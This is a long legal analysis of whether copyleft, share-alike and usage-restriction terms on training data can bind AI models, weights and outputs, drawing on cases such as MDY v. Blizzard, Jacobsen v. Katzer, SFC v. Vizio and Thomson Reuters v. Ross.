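# Can licence conditions on training data bind the AI models and outputs built from it?

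## Licences, contracts and the routes from data to model

A copyright licence permits someone to use a work in ways that the law otherwise reserves to its owner. People who publish software, writing, photographs or datasets for others to reuse usually attach a licence, and many add terms. A programmer might let anyone copy and change a program, provided that whoever distributes a changed version uses the same licence and supplies the source code. Programmers call this rule copyleft, and the equivalent in licences for text, images and data is share-alike. Other publishers add usage restrictions, which forbid purposes such as commercial use or surveillance.

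Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models copy licensed material in bulk to train them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs come close to the training examples. The company can then sell access to the model or publish the weights without passing on the examples or their licences. Whether the original terms still bind anyone at that point is disputed. The answer determines how much say the people who make training data have over what models do and how companies release them.

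In a hypothetical case, a volunteer group publishes 10,000 annotated files. Its members made and annotated the material, so they own whatever copyright there is. Their licence lets anyone copy and adapt the files, but anyone who shares an adaptation must use the same licence, and nobody may use the files for surveillance. A company downloads the files, trains a model on them and much other data, and sells access to the model over the internet. One of its customers publishes some of the model's outputs. A rival company, whose staff have never seen the volunteers' website, collects those outputs and trains a second model on them, a practice known as distillation.

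### Conditions and covenants

Copyright gives an author a short list of exclusive rights. In the United States, they are the rights to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works, meaning works that recast, transform or adapt its protected expression. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. A licence is therefore needed only where the law requires permission. Nobody needs one to learn a fact from a book or to write another book on the same subject, even if the author tries to attach terms to those acts.

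Even where the reader needs permission, some licence terms are enforceable only under contract law. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Callahan (2010) gave the working definitions for the federal appeals court for the western United States. A condition is a term that limits the scope of the permission, so breaking it may infringe copyright. A covenant is any other promise in the licence, and breaking it gives the owner only a contract claim.

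The case concerned Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard's terms of use forbade bots, and MDY sold a bot called Glider that played the early levels automatically. A player's computer copies the game into memory whenever the game runs. Blizzard argued that permission to make that copy depended on obeying the terms, so a player who used a bot was copying illegally. The court disagreed. Nothing in the terms made the permission depend on obeying the ban, and the state law governing the contract favours reading an ambiguous term as a covenant rather than a condition, because a failed condition can cost a party all its rights. The court also required a link between the condition and one of copyright's exclusive rights, and running Glider neither copied nor altered the game. Without that requirement, any software owner could turn conduct it disliked into infringement by making the licence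 conditional on avoiding it.

Callahan illustrates this with an example from an earlier case. A book's licence allows the licensee to make one copy but forbids reading the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaches the contract, because reading is not one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights.

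The volunteers' share-alike term fits this test well because it governs the sharing of adaptations, which copyright reserves to the owner. Their ban on surveillance is harder to classify. It might forbid copying the files to build a surveillance system. That would be a limit on copying, and Callahan cited a case in which an architect was likely to prove infringement against a licensee who had used the plans for a project outside the licence. But if the ban forbids using the finished model to watch a crowd, it looks much more like the example of the last ten pages. The drafting also matters, because the words "provided that" signal a condition under California contract law, as the law-firm blog Filewrapper noted in its account of *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, an early case on an open-source licence.

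### How the GPL limits its own reach

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), or GPL, is the best-known copyleft licence, and its conditions reach no further than the rights copyright law already gives the owner. Anyone who passes on a modified version of a program must license the entire work, with all its parts, under the GPL. However, to "modify" a program means to copy from it or adapt it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", other than by making an exact copy, and only the result counts as a work "based on" the program. To "propagate" a program means to do something that would otherwise lead to liability for infringement, except running the program or changing a private copy. Whether a trained model falls under the GPL is therefore a question of copyright law that the licence's text alone cannot settle.

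Other clauses in the GPL support the same conclusion. The licence acknowledges fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. People can receive or run a program without accepting the GPL, but they accept it if they modify or propagate the program. The licence covers a program's output only if the output's content makes it the program itself or a work based on it.

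The copyleft duties, moreover, begin only when someone "conveys" the work, which means enabling other people to make or receive copies. Letting them use it over a network, with no transfer of a copy, does not count. So a company that sold online access to a model would owe its customers no source code under the GPL, even if a court decided that the model was a work based on GPL code. (A sister licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, adds requirements for use over a network.)

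The GPL would also be a poor choice for the volunteers' ban on surveillance. It permits a short list of added terms, such as requirements to preserve attribution, but treats any other added limit as a "further restriction" that recipients may remove. A group that wants both copyleft and a usage restriction needs a different licence.

### What a contract adds

A contract can restrict conduct that copyright law allows. If a reader has promised not to read the last ten pages, a court can hold the reader to that promise. But under the rule of privity, a contract binds only its parties. Callahan quoted another appeals court, which said that a copyright is "a right against the world", whereas contracts generally affect only their parties. If the company accepted the volunteers' terms, the volunteers can sue it for breach. The rival took its data from a customer's website and never agreed to those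 terms, so the volunteers have no contract to enforce against it.

Even the company may deny that it agreed to anything. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that an open-source licence is a one-sided grant that needs no assent from the user, whereas a separate usage policy binds people only if they agreed to it or had adequate notice of it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms behind a hyperlink. The paper discusses policies that developers attach to models, but the difficulty is at least as great for data, because a company may gather files with an automated crawler without any employee opening the page that carries the terms.

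American law adds a further obstacle, pre-emption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims, potentially including contract claims, that concern the kind of work copyright covers and assert a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. Courts commonly test equivalence by looking for an "extra element" that the claimant must prove beyond copying or distribution, and that makes the claim different in kind from infringement. A promise to pay for each use can supply that element, but a bare promise not to copy may not.

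Courts disagree on whether the promise itself is enough. Midpage's summary of *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard* includes the argument that contractual rights are not equivalent to copyright's exclusive rights, and the court sent back for trial Blizzard's claim that MDY had interfered with its contracts with players. By contrast, in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had taken its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms, because it considered this in substance a copyright claim.

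Privity and pre-emption both limit a data licence. The closer a promise comes to "do not copy", the greater the risk that copyright law displaces it. A ban on surveillance is safer from pre-emption because it restricts something other than copying, but for the same reason copyright gives the volunteers little help against someone who never agreed to the ban.

### From the files to a second model

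Which of these rules matters depends on what each person in the chain does. The training part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, which the Office issued as a pre-publication version in May 2025, examines the process act by act. Its analysis does not bind courts, and the Office had not yet formally published it in mid-2026, when Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* discussed its standing. The table follows the Office's analysis for the first four steps and extends it to the fifth.

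| Step | What someone does | Exclusive right it may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Downloads the files, converts them, filters them and sometimes rewrites them | Reproduction; derivative works if the rewriting adapts the originals |
| Training copies | Moves the dataset to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches | Reproduction |
| Weights | Copies or publishes the trained model | Reproduction, derivative works and distribution, if the weights hold protected expression |
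| Outputs | Prompts the model and publishes the result | Reproduction and derivative works, if the result is close enough to a file; perhaps public display or performance |
| Successor model | Trains the published weights further, or trains a new model on the outputs | Reproduction, if the weights or outputs carry protected expression from the files |

Preparing a dataset can separate files from their licences. Developers often merge many collections into one. For example, the Pile, which has been used to train several language models, combines 22. Developers also remove text that has little training value, sometimes including the author's name and the copyright notice. The files used for training may then carry no record of their source or licence terms.

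Few dispute that the first two steps involve copying. *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), a brief from Creative Commons, which publishes the CC BY-SA share-alike licence, describes courts and policymakers as having largely accepted this, while still debating the purpose of the copies and their legal effect. Some copies inside the computer may be too short-lived to count. One US appeals court found no lasting copy where a system held each piece of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. That reasoning is unlikely to help the company, because it will have stored the whole dataset on disk beforehand.

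Opinion is much more divided on the weights. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copying them infringes a work's copyright only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from that work. This happens through memorisation, the storing of training material in the weights in a form from which someone can reproduce it. On this view, a model could gain much of its skill from the volunteers' files without containing anything the volunteers own. But if it has memorised some of the files, liability could extend to people who copied the weights but played no part in the training.

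A developer can build a successor model from an earlier model's weights or from its outputs. Perplexity and Nvidia took the published weights of Meta's Llama 3 and trained them further to make Sonar and Nemotron. A developer who does this starts with a full copy of the earlier model, including anything it has memorised. The rival in the invented case never had the weights, so the volunteers' expression can reach its model only through the outputs it collected, and most of those may contain none. The first company may also lack a copyright of its own to rely on. Chae and colleagues think weights and AI-generated outputs are unlikely to qualify for protection because copyright requires a human author, though they note that no precedent settles the point.

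### Five questions

Any dispute over a data licence and a model comes down to some or all of these.

1. *Did training need permission?* Fair use may excuse the company's copying in the United States. In the European Union, text and data mining exceptions allow copying for automated analysis, though outside scientific research an owner can opt out in machine-readable form. If an exception covers what the company did, the company never needed the volunteers' licence. If none does, could the volunteers make their permission to copy depend on what the company later does with the model, or would such a term lack the link to an exclusive right that Callahan required?

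2. *Is the model a copy or a derivative work of the files?* If it is, the share-alike term has something to attach to. There would still be the matter of whether selling access amounts to sharing the model.

3. *Is the output a copy or a derivative work?* The customer's position may change from one output to the next, since a model can reproduce an annotation almost word for word and then produce a thousand texts that owe it nothing recognisable. The answer matters to the rival too, because those outputs are its training data.

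4. *Does a contract bind this user regardless?* The company may have accepted the volunteers' terms when it downloaded the files. The customer accepted the company's terms, which may not mention the volunteers at all. The rival may have accepted neither. And would a claim for breach survive pre-emption?

5. *What would a court order?* Contract damages generally cover only the loss that the breach caused, and a group that gives its files away will struggle to show one. Copyright offers much more: the infringer's profits or, for works registered in time, statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, as well as injunctions and the seizure of infringing articles. If a court counted each of the 10,000 files as a separate work and awarded the maximum, the bill would come to $1.5 billion; if it treated the collection as one work, $150,000. Money may not be what the volunteers want. Would a judge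 stop the company selling access, make it delete the model, or make it publish the weights under the volunteers' licence?

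## Copyleft in court: from Jacobsen v. Katzer to SFC v. Vizio

Judges have little experience of ordering anyone to publish a model's weights, but they have heard disputes over open-source code for more than twenty years. Programmers have sued under copyleft and similar licences in the United States, Germany and France, and have obtained injunctions, damages and many settlements. If a court accepts that a share-alike term on training data applies to a model, these software cases are the best guide to what it might order.

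### What makes a licence term a condition

Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, ran an open-source project that wrote software for controlling model trains. The project used the Artistic License, which is less restrictive than the GPL but requires anyone who distributes a changed version to describe the changes. Matthew Katzer's company, which sold a competing program, had copied some of the project's files and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes. The trial court refused Jacobsen's request for a preliminary injunction because it read the licence's terms as covenants. That left him with a contract claim, which made an injunction harder to get.

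In August 2008 the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the lower court's refusal to grant an injunction. The Artistic License describes its terms as conditions and grants permission "provided that" the user meets them, so the court held that breaking them could infringe copyright and that a court could issue an injunction to stop it. It also rejected the idea that an author who charges nothing has nothing to lose, since open-source projects gain users, reputation and improvements from the terms they set.

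After the appeal, the trial court again denied Jacobsen a preliminary injunction, this time for lack of evidence of harm, and dismissed his contract claim as pre-empted. The case settled in 2010, when Katzer paid $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction. The appeal had given open-source authors a much better legal position, but it hadn't compelled anyone to publish anything.

Two years after the *Jacobsen* appeal, Callahan's opinion in *MDY v. Blizzard* narrowed the circumstances in which breaching a licence infringes copyright. The words "provided that" are not enough, because the breach must also involve one of copyright's exclusive rights. Callahan allowed a likely exception for payment. A licensee who keeps copying without paying may infringe, even though collecting money is not an exclusive right, because payment is closely tied to every commercial licence.

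The link requirement favours share-alike terms because a company breaches them while distributing an adaptation, which needs the owner's permission. A company usually breaches a ban on surveillance later, when it runs the finished system. Running a program copies it into memory, but that copying did not satisfy the link requirement in Blizzard's case.

If the ban were worded as a limit on copying the files, it would apply earlier and be more likely to count as a condition. It would cover a firm that set out to build a surveillance system, but probably not one that trained a general model and sold it to a police force two years later, because that firm had no forbidden purpose when it copied the files.

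When applied to models, share-alike meets the link requirement only if the weights are a copy or an adaptation of the licensed files. A licence clause declaring that weights count as either cannot settle whether they do.

### What copyright owners have won

The earliest court victories came in Germany. Harald Welte, who wrote part of the Linux code that filters network traffic, found that makers of home routers were shipping the code without the GPL's text or the source code. In 2004 a Munich court barred one of them, Sitecom, from distributing the software unless it complied with the licence. In 2006 a Frankfurt court made another, D-Link, reimburse Welte for buying a device, analysing its software and hiring lawyers. Welte's project, gpl-violations.org, settled many more cases without a judgment.

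The Munich order shows how a copyright injunction affects a copyleft violator. Sitecom could either publish the source code and keep selling its products, or remove the code from them. The court did not have to decide which files a complete release would contain.

The first US suit over the GPL came in September 2007, according to the open-source news site FOSS Force, when two developers of BusyBox, a compact set of standard tools for small devices, sued Monsoon Multimedia. Monsoon settled within weeks, agreeing to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against other device makers followed and mostly ended the same way. The law firm Proskauer says open-source disputes rarely reach court because the advocacy groups that enforce the licences usually resolve them first.

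One of the later BusyBox suits did produce a judgment. In December 2009 Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, and a BusyBox developer sued Best Buy and 13 other companies. One defendant, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, stopped defending itself. In July 2010 the judge awarded $90,000 in statutory damages, three times the ordinary maximum for one work because the infringement was wilful, and nearly $48,000 in fees and costs. She also forbade further distribution and ordered Westinghouse to hand over its remaining infringing televisions. The ruling is weak evidence of what a well-funded defendant would face, because it was a default judgment against an insolvent company. But the judge did not order Westinghouse to publish its code, even though nobody was in court to object.

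The largest sums have gone to companies that also sold their code. Artifex offers Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF and PostScript files, under a copyleft licence or, for a fee, a commercial one. It sued the South Korean office-software maker Hancom, which had built Ghostscript into its own product without paying or sharing source code. In 2017 a federal judge in California let the contract claim proceed alongside the copyright claim, and later held that a jury could use the price of the commercial licence to measure damages. The parties settled in December 2017 on undisclosed terms.

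The French company Entr'Ouvert also sold commercial licences for its GPL-licensed identity software, Lasso. The telecoms group Orange used Lasso in a system for a French government portal, and Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. For years the French courts treated the case as a contract dispute and refused to hear the infringement claim. The country's highest civil court reversed that approach in 2022, and in February 2024 the Paris appeal court found infringement. Its award included €500,000 for lost earnings and €150,000 for moral harm. Both cases partly address the problem that people who give their work away have no loss to claim. A dataset publisher that sells an alternative licence can use its price as evidence of loss, but the volunteers with the 10,000 files have no such price to show the court.

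Christoph Hellwig, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), sued VMware, arguing that it had combined kernel code with its own code in a single program, so the GPL covered all of it. The Hamburg regional court dismissed the claim in 2016 because Hellwig had not shown which protected parts were his and that VMware had used them. It therefore never decided whether the GPL covered the whole program, which would have been a valuable ruling on how far copyleft extends. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2019. The kernel had an estimated 20,000 or more contributors by 2020, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*, so almost anyone who sues over the kernel on their own would face the same difficulty.

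When a dataset has hundreds of contributors, a claimant must first prove who made which files and then trace those files to a model. Hellwig could compare lines of code, but a trained model contains no such lines, so the claimant would have to rely on training records or on outputs that reproduce the files.

### An atlas and a chess engine

Two other disputes tested how much of a larger product a licence covers. Art Drauglis, an amateur photographer, had posted a picture of a canal lock online under a Creative Commons share-alike licence. Kappa Map Group put it on the cover of a county street atlas, which it sold under ordinary copyright. Drauglis argued that Kappa should have released the atlas under the same licence as the picture. In August 2015 a federal judge in Washington ruled for Kappa. The licence applied share-alike to derivative works but not to collective works, which gather separate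 pieces into a whole. The atlas was a collective work because its maps were not based on the photograph.

On that reasoning, a company that merges the volunteers' files with 21 other collections need not license the whole dataset under the volunteers' terms. The effect on a model is less obvious. A model is hardly a collective work, because training does not keep the files as distinct parts, like the cover and maps of an atlas. But Drauglis lost because the atlas was not based on the photograph in the legal sense, and a developer can argue that weights containing none of the volunteers' expression are likewise not based on their files.

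The dispute between the developers of Stockfish and the German company ChessBase came closer to the question of AI models because it involved a neural network. Stockfish is a free chess program licensed under version 3 of the GPL. It searches possible moves and uses a small neural network to judge the resulting positions. ChessBase sold Fat Fritz 2, which was largely Stockfish with a different, larger network. In July 2021, two leading Stockfish developers sued ChessBase in Munich.

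They said publicly that ChessBase had hidden the origins of Fat Fritz 2 and another product, Houdini 6, and had not given buyers the information and source code that the GPL requires. They had therefore terminated ChessBase's licence and wanted the court to enforce the termination. This case was about the program, and they did not need to claim that the weights of ChessBase's network were adapted from Stockfish, because ChessBase was distributing Stockfish's code with them.

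The two sides settled in November 2022. ChessBase agreed to stop selling products with Stockfish code in them for a year, after which it could use the code under the GPL again. It also agreed to appoint a compliance officer for free software. No judge ruled on whether the GPL covers weights that a company ships with a GPL program. The case shows how copyleft can give copyright holders leverage over a product that contains a model, but it is little help to someone whose only connection with the product is that the model was trained on their data.

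### A television buyer sues for source code

The claimants in these cases owned copyright in the work, or said they did. But in its suit against the television maker Vizio, SFC claims the source code as a customer who bought the televisions. If the claim succeeds, enforcing copyleft will no longer depend on copyright owners who have the time, money and proof of authorship to sue.

An SFC employee bought a Vizio TV in March 2018 and found no source code with it, although it ran Linux. According to SFC's complaint, as PPC Land recounts it, Vizio sent six versions of the code after SFC complained, but none would fully compile into a working program. Vizio stopped replying in January 2020. SFC bought three more models in July 2021 and sued that October in Orange County, California. It wants to adapt the software, partly so that owners can avoid having their viewing tracked. Vizio has a large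 financial stake in that tracking, since the complaint puts its 2022 gross profit from advertising and data sales at nearly $300 million, against $15 million from hardware.

Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) asked the court to make Vizio hand over the complete source code, not to award money. SFC's *Current Status of Vizio Case* describes this remedy as specific performance, an order to do exactly what the contract promised. The licences at issue are version 2 of the GPL and its companion for software libraries, the LGPL. Under the GPL, a company that ships a program in executable form must supply the source code with it or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to give the code to "any third party".

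#### The pre-emption ruling

Vizio's first defence was that federal copyright law displaced the claim, and it had a respectable argument for this. The GPL permits copying and distribution "provided that" the distributor supplies source code, and *Jacobsen* had treated those words as indicating a condition. If supplying source code is a condition, failing to do so is copyright infringement, and only a copyright owner can sue for that. Vizio could also quote SFC's own complaint in the 2009 BusyBox suit, which had called the same failure copyright infringement.

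Two courts rejected the defence. Vizio had moved the case to federal court, but in May 2022 Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to state court. She considered the right to receive source code close to "the very opposite" of copyright's exclusive rights, which let owners stop others from copying. She also said the duty to supply the code was "best characterized as a covenant".

The state judge, Sandy Leal, reached the same result on pre-emption in the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023), issued that December. She applied the "extra element" test and found the element in Vizio's alleged failure to disclose source code. Leal followed the ruling in *Artifex* and an earlier one from Texas, *Versata v. Ameriprise* (2014), in which a customer had brought a similar claim over someone else's GPL code. (That makes *Versata* an exception to the history in DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling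 on General Public License compliance* (2026), in which copyright holders brought all the earlier American cases on this version of the GPL.)

Jacobsen's contract claim had failed on this ground, so Leal had to explain why SFC's was different. She wrote that Jacobsen's claim amounted to little more than a promise not to infringe, while SFC was asking for the code itself, "a remedy that is not available under the Copyright Act".

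That distinction is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether the duty to provide source code is a covenant or a condition. Staton called it a covenant, while the GPL's text and *Jacobsen*'s reasoning point towards a condition. Leal did not have to choose, because a claimant with two possible claims may bring only one. The most workable reading is that the same clause supports both claims, so a copyright owner can sue to stop distribution without source code, and someone entitled to the code can sue to get it. An appeal court could still disagree, since California precedent holds that Congress meant to displace most contract claims over copyrighted works.

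The ruling favours promises to do something over promises to refrain. A data licence term that requires a developer to publish its weights or document its training data therefore has a better chance of surviving pre-emption than a bare promise not to copy, because copyright law never requires those acts.

#### Who may enforce the GPL

SFC had made no contract with the Linux developers or anyone else who wrote the code, so it also had to overcome privity, the rule that generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. It claimed to be a third-party beneficiary, an outsider who may enforce a contract because the parties meant it to benefit that outsider. Under California's test, the outsider must in fact benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's objectives and the parties'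 reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the third requirement.

In her 2023 order, Leal was sympathetic to SFC. She reasoned that buyers could be sure of getting source code only if they could sue for it, because copyright holders would bear the whole cost of a lawsuit and gain nothing from it. Vizio warned of tens of thousands of suits, but Leal thought it fairer to put that risk on a licensee that had broken the terms than to leave enforcement to the licensors. However, she was ruling on Vizio's request to end the case early and held only that there was enough evidence for a trial. *TV Software*, an article on the German news site heise online, went further and reported that the 2023 decisions had established buyers' right to enforce the licences.

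SFC had also asked for a ruling in its own favour on this question, and Leal refused in March 2024. Vizio relied on an FAQ in which the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, said that only the copyright holder or someone assigned the copyright could enforce the licence. SFC's Bradley Kuhn had written much the same in 2012. Leal had excluded the FAQ as hearsay in 2023, but in the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2024) she overruled SFC's objections to Vizio's evidence and held that the evidence put the parties' expectations in dispute.

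The foundation has since taken SFC's side. Its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, testified that third parties should be able to enforce the licence, but Leal indicated in December 2025 that the new testimony did not cancel out the old statements. The problem began with a website help page written long after the licence. A data licence can avoid this problem by stating who may sue.

#### The rulings of December 2025

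SFC's second theory did not depend on third-party rights. A menu on Vizio's televisions contained an offer to provide source code on request for a processing fee. In April 2023 SFC's systems administrator, Paul Visscher, asked for the code in a live chat with Vizio's customer support. SFC argued that this exchange formed a direct contract between it and Vizio.

On 4 December 2025 Judge Leal indicated that she was inclined to agree with Software Freedom Conservancy. The Orange County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings* would have recognised Vizio's duty to provide the complete source code for one television model. Vizio objected that Visscher had not said whom he worked for, but an agent can make a contract for an employer without naming it. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reported the ruling on the morning of the hearing and cautioned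 that tentative rulings are not final.

Nineteen days later Leal granted Vizio's motion on a separate point, ruling that the licences did not oblige it to let owners reinstall modified software on a television and have the set keep working. SFC had pointed to the GPL's definition of source code, which includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". In the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Leal held that Vizio must provide code that people can obtain, change and use in other applications. She found nothing in the text that required Vizio to keep its televisions working after a change, and she refused to imply such a duty. She noted that the drafters could have included one, and she held its absence to be "dispositive". Version 3 of the GPL does require installation information for some products, but it did not apply to the software in dispute.

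SFC replied the next day, in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), that it had never claimed the duty Leal rejected. It said it expects the installation scripts and a working Linux system, but does not expect Vizio's own television application to keep working once the software is modified. On that account, SFC lost very little. But heise online pointed out that owners who cannot install anything on a locked device have no easy way to check that the code they receive is the code the device runs.

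#### A trial without a verdict

The trial was due to begin on 12 January 2026. Four days earlier, the Orange County Superior Court postponed the final pretrial hearing because it was still busy with a 2020 case (*Minute Order*, 2026). Kühn (2026) explained in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* that this effectively took the trial off the calendar.

In February Leal ruled on SFC's own motion and sent both of its theories to trial. According to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, an account of the order by the law firm Baker Botts, she found the third-party question unsettled because the evidence about what the licence was intended to do conflicted. She also found factual disputes about when the request for source code took place and who made it, which reopened the theory she had been ready to accept in December.

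*A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026) gave the trial dates as 10 to 19 August 2026. In December, the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) case page listed the trial for "late 2026" and the case as ongoing, with no verdict. The page's last dated update was from February, so it is poor evidence of what happened in August, but the changed date suggests that the court postponed the trial again. More than five years after SFC sued, no court has issued a final ruling on whether a buyer can enforce the GPL.

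### From source code to weights

In the eleven disputes below, no court ordered a defendant to release its own source code.

| Dispute | Result | Source code released by court order? |
|---|---|---|
| Welte v. Sitecom (2004) | Ban on distribution without compliance | No |
| Welte v. D-Link (2006) | Payment of Welte's costs | No |
| BusyBox developers v. Monsoon (2007) | Settlement: source code, compliance officer, undisclosed payment | No |
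| Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008–2010) | Settlement: $100,000 and an agreed injunction | No |
| SFC v. Westinghouse (2010) | $90,000 plus fees and costs, a ban on distribution, surrender of televisions | No |
| Drauglis v. Kappa Map (2015) | Claim failed | No |
| Hellwig v. VMware (2016–2019) | Claim failed | No |
| Artifex v. Hancom (2017) | Confidential settlement | No |
| Stockfish v. ChessBase (2022) | Settlement: sales stopped for a year, compliance officer | No |
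| Entr'Ouvert v. Orange (2024) | Damages, including €500,000 for lost earnings | No |
| SFC v. Vizio (2021–) | Awaiting a verdict | Not so far |

The count understates what copyleft has achieved. Monsoon published its code because a lawsuit threatened its sales, and other companies have presumably published theirs after receiving letters that never became public. Copyleft has worked mainly because a company that has built a product around Linux, when threatened with an injunction, usually finds it cheaper to publish some source code than to withdraw the product.

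A model developer would face a similar calculation with higher stakes on both sides. After Hellwig's appeal failed, VMware said it would remove the disputed Linux component from its product anyway. A developer cannot take one dataset out of a finished model like that, and may have to train the model again. An injunction against distributing the model would therefore give the volunteers a strong hand in negotiations. But for a company that sells access to the model, publishing the weights means giving away the product. Many developers would rather pay or retrain, and a copyright injunction would leave them free to do so. (Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models, but under other laws.)

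An order to publish the weights would more naturally come from contract law, which is why *Vizio* matters for AI models. If SFC wins specific performance, that would show that a court can compel a company to hand over what an open licence requires it to share. The volunteers would still need a licence that requires the release of weights. Leal's December ruling suggests how a judge might read one that does not. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. For a model, that could mean the weights, or the training code and data as well, and a developer would argue that drafters who wanted any of these should have named them. The company might also have no right to publish data it had licensed from others, and a judge will hesitate to order it to breach those licences.

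Checking compliance would be harder still. The buyer of a locked television can examine the software on its chips, but a customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its outputs and would struggle to tell whether the company was running the weights it had published.

Even if SFC wins, third-party rights only widen the group of people who can sue, and the defendant must still be a party to the contract. Vizio is open to a contract claim because it took GPL software and shipped it under the GPL's terms. The rival that trained on a customer's published outputs took nothing under the volunteers' licence, so naming more beneficiaries in that licence would not support a contract claim against it.

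## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: does training need a licence at all?

Sitecom and D-Link needed the GPL because no exception to copyright lets a company ship someone else's code in thousands of routers. They could sell their products lawfully only by meeting the licence's conditions. A company that trains a model may not need a licence, because copyright law may already permit the copying that training involves. If it does, the company can ignore the licence's conditions.

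The US Supreme Court stated this principle in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), adding that being refused permission does not count against a fair user. CC BY-SA likewise does not require users to follow its terms where a copyright exception covers their use. The volunteers would then have, at most, a contract claim against a company that had accepted their terms.

American judges decide whether a use is fair case by case, weighing four factors listed in the Copyright Act:

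1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual summaries.
3. How much of the work the user took.
4. The effect on the work's value or on the potential market for it.

The user has to prove fair use. The first and fourth factors usually matter most, and the main disagreements about AI training concern them.

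### A refused licence and 25,000 memos

The first US appeals court to apply these factors to AI training did so in a dispute between two legal research companies. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it lacked examples showing which passages answer which questions.

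Ross asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), says the writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they graded as great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. LegalEase had told its lawyers not to just copy and paste headnotes into the questions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Does Training an AI Model Using Copyrighted Works Infringe the Owner's Copyright* (2025), but many questions stayed very close to the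 headnotes.

Ross therefore trained on a contractor's rewording of the headnotes, somewhat as the rival in the volunteers' case trains on another model's outputs. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, although the questions differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge reviewed these and concluded that any reasonable juror would say the writers had copied 2,243 of them. His ruling on infringement covered only those, so Thomson Reuters' copyright still applied after the human rewriting, but only where its editors' wording remained.

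On appeal, Ross accepted responsibility for its contractors' copying, so the court did not have to decide how far a developer is responsible for its data suppliers' actions.

### A judge changes his mind

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 for copyright infringement and for interference with its contracts. Ross shut down its platform the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in Delaware's federal trial court, left fair use to a jury. He was unsure whether Thomson Reuters intended to license headnotes for AI training and whether Ross competed with Westlaw, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Is*.

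Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, revised his earlier ruling and rejected the fair use defence without a jury. He found that Ross's use was not transformative because it had taken the headnotes to build a competing tool more easily. The second and third factors favoured Ross, because headnotes involve limited creativity and Ross's users never saw them. But Bibas gave most weight to the fourth factor, holding that harm to a *potential* market for AI training data was enough for it to favour Thomson Reuters.

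Matthew Sag, a law professor who studies copyright and AI, wrote in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that the opinion barely engaged with the relevant case law. He still thought the finding of market harm might be reasonable on these facts, since Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

### What the appeals court decided

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Its opinion was sealed when Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported the result, but the court released it the next day. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

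She first considered whether Thomson Reuters owned anything in the headnotes, since they summarise public documents. She held that it did, because its editors had to decide which point of law each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to put them concisely. The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would qualify. A similar distinction probably applies within the volunteers' dataset. An annotation that explains a file in two or three sentences is likely to be original enough for copyright, while a one-word label almost certainly is not, and a copyright licence cannot control the use of material that copyright does not protect.

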